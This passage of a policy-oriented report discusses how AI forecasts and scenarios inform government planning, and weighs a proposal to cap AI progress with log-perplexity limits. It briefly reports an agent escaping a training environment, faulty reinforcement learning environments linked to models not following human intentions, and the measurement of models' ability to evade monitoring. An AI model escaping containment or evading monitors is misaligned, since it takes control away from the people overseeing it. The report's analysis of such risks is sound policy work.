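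Even a correct pair of conditional forecasts can mislead a minister about cause and effect. Suppose repairs always halve the risk of an attack, from 40% to 20% when the threat is high and from 10% to 5% when it is low, and that the two threat levels are equally likely. Ministers pay for repairs in 90% of cases when the threat is high and in 10% when it is low. The chance of an attack is then 18.5% if the minister pays and 13% if not. Attacks are more likely when the minister pays, even though repairs halve the risk, because ministers pay mostly when the threat is high. Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving a separate pair of forecasts for each threat level, or by assuming that the minister decides by tossing a coin.

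Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If the minister pays for the repairs, nobody will learn how accurate the forecast of what would happen without them was. Forecasters can build a track record only over many similar decisions, and governments make few decisions about AI that closely resemble one another.

### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues advise using AI forecasts to build scenarios, not as dates to plan around. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and requires preparation. Several public bodies have written AI scenarios of this kind. The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways AI progress might continue or slow down.

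The British scenarios differ in more than the pace of progress. For the original version, more than 70 experts helped the Government Office for Science choose five important uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how widely people can obtain it. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The June 2026 update adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and again has five scenarios.

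| AI by 2030 | Scenario | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited adoption; security measures contain most harms |
| Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open Frontier | Considerable job losses; security measures struggle |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | Workers find new roles; the economy booms |
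| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Transformation Economy | Widespread job losses; profits go largely abroad |
| Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Very high growth, but severe risks from misaligned AI |

Job losses are worse in Open Frontier than in Augmented Growth, even though AI is less capable. A labour ministry that forecast only capability would therefore prepare for the wrong scenario. The hospital plan has a similar weakness because its trigger depends on the best agent in the world, while the harm in Open Frontier comes partly from models that anyone can download. The plan should therefore include tests of those models too, and its danger level may need to be lower because far more people could use them in an attack.

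The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios because it argues that more data and calculation can't resolve uncertainty this deep. Without probabilities, a planner can't calculate an average cost but can still compare the worst outcomes, as in the two-stage plan. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that departments can test policies against them. They focus on the world in 2030, so a planner who wants triggers for 2027 or 2028 will have to add the intermediate values.

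### Limits on log-perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using a measure of the path of AI capabilities to control that path. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that many researchers were alarmed by METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled and by an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that calls for a coordinated slowdown were growing. Pachocki, the chief scientist, then proposed common limits on log-perplexity. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

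Whereas the ministry's trigger leaves the government racing to finish a safeguard before the danger arrives, a limit requires developers to hold back the next model until the safeguard is ready. If everyone complies, nobody has to forecast the arrival date or the warning time. But a limit needs a better measure than a trigger does, because it fails if a model can become dangerous without reaching it, while a trigger that comes somewhat early only wastes money.

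Log-perplexity has advantages for this purpose because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do and it reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who is unsure it is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute because it reflects those improvements. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, calls it a natural metric for setting limits.

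Kaplan welcomed the data and offered to work on shared measures, but he had three objections, the most serious being that loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal reports that GPT-4.5 reached a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, while o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and scored 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can do, not the most, which is what a limit has to cap.

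Ivanov estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each one's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds elsewhere, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and two years under an unchanged limit would still add about 14 points, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially once a limit gives their developers a reason to put more effort into later training.

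Kaplan also warns that a company could game the measure by changing its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no effort, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Ordinary differences between developers are easier to handle. Ivanov corrected for tokenizers and measured perplexity on code, web pages and other text, and the choice of text hardly affected his result. Inspectors could do the same with closed models if they had access, but they would still have to detect deliberate tricks.

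Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers would move effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will stop following human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Capability might then jump each time the limit loosened, leaving outsiders with less warning than before.

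Kaplan would also measure the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures. This proposal would close the largest gap, but the new measures have weaknesses. A developer can lower a capability score by giving the model less time, and METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up at Anthropic. Kahn reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how the company divides its computing power between capability and safety research, so Kaplan's auditors would need more access than METR had.

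OpenAI argues that companies have to share limits, because a careful company that slows down alone will fall behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. On present evidence, a limit on log-perplexity could be one of several, but a developer could stay within it and still build a much more dangerous model.

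### Whether forecasts have changed decisions

Outside AI, there is good evidence that both kinds of forecast can change what people do. In a randomised trial in 250 Indian villages, Fiona Burlig and colleagues gave some farmers a forecast of the date the monsoon would begin, which was the information they needed. Farmers who learned that it would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who learned that it would come earlier spent more on their crops.

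Moore's law, which forecast a path, had a similar influence. Sarma and colleagues describe how the semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that chip makers, investors and governments could plan around the same rate of progress. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". When people plan around a forecast in this way, they help make it come true, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of the forecaster's skill.

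The evidence that AI forecasts affect decisions is much weaker. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its earlier scenarios to test policies, but a department can test a policy in a workshop without changing it. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but this doesn't show that the forecast influenced his decisions.

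Events and measurements seem to have influenced AI companies' recent decisions to slow down more than forecasts did. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. METR's assessment had appeared shortly before, which suggests but does not establish a connection.

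None of these AI cases shows that a forecast, whether of a date or a path, led to a better decision than people would have made without it. A government could start collecting such evidence cheaply. Officials would write down what they intend to do before they see a forecast, then record what they changed and why. They could also note whether the danger followed each time an indicator reached its trigger. After ten or twenty triggers, they would know roughly how often their alarms were false.
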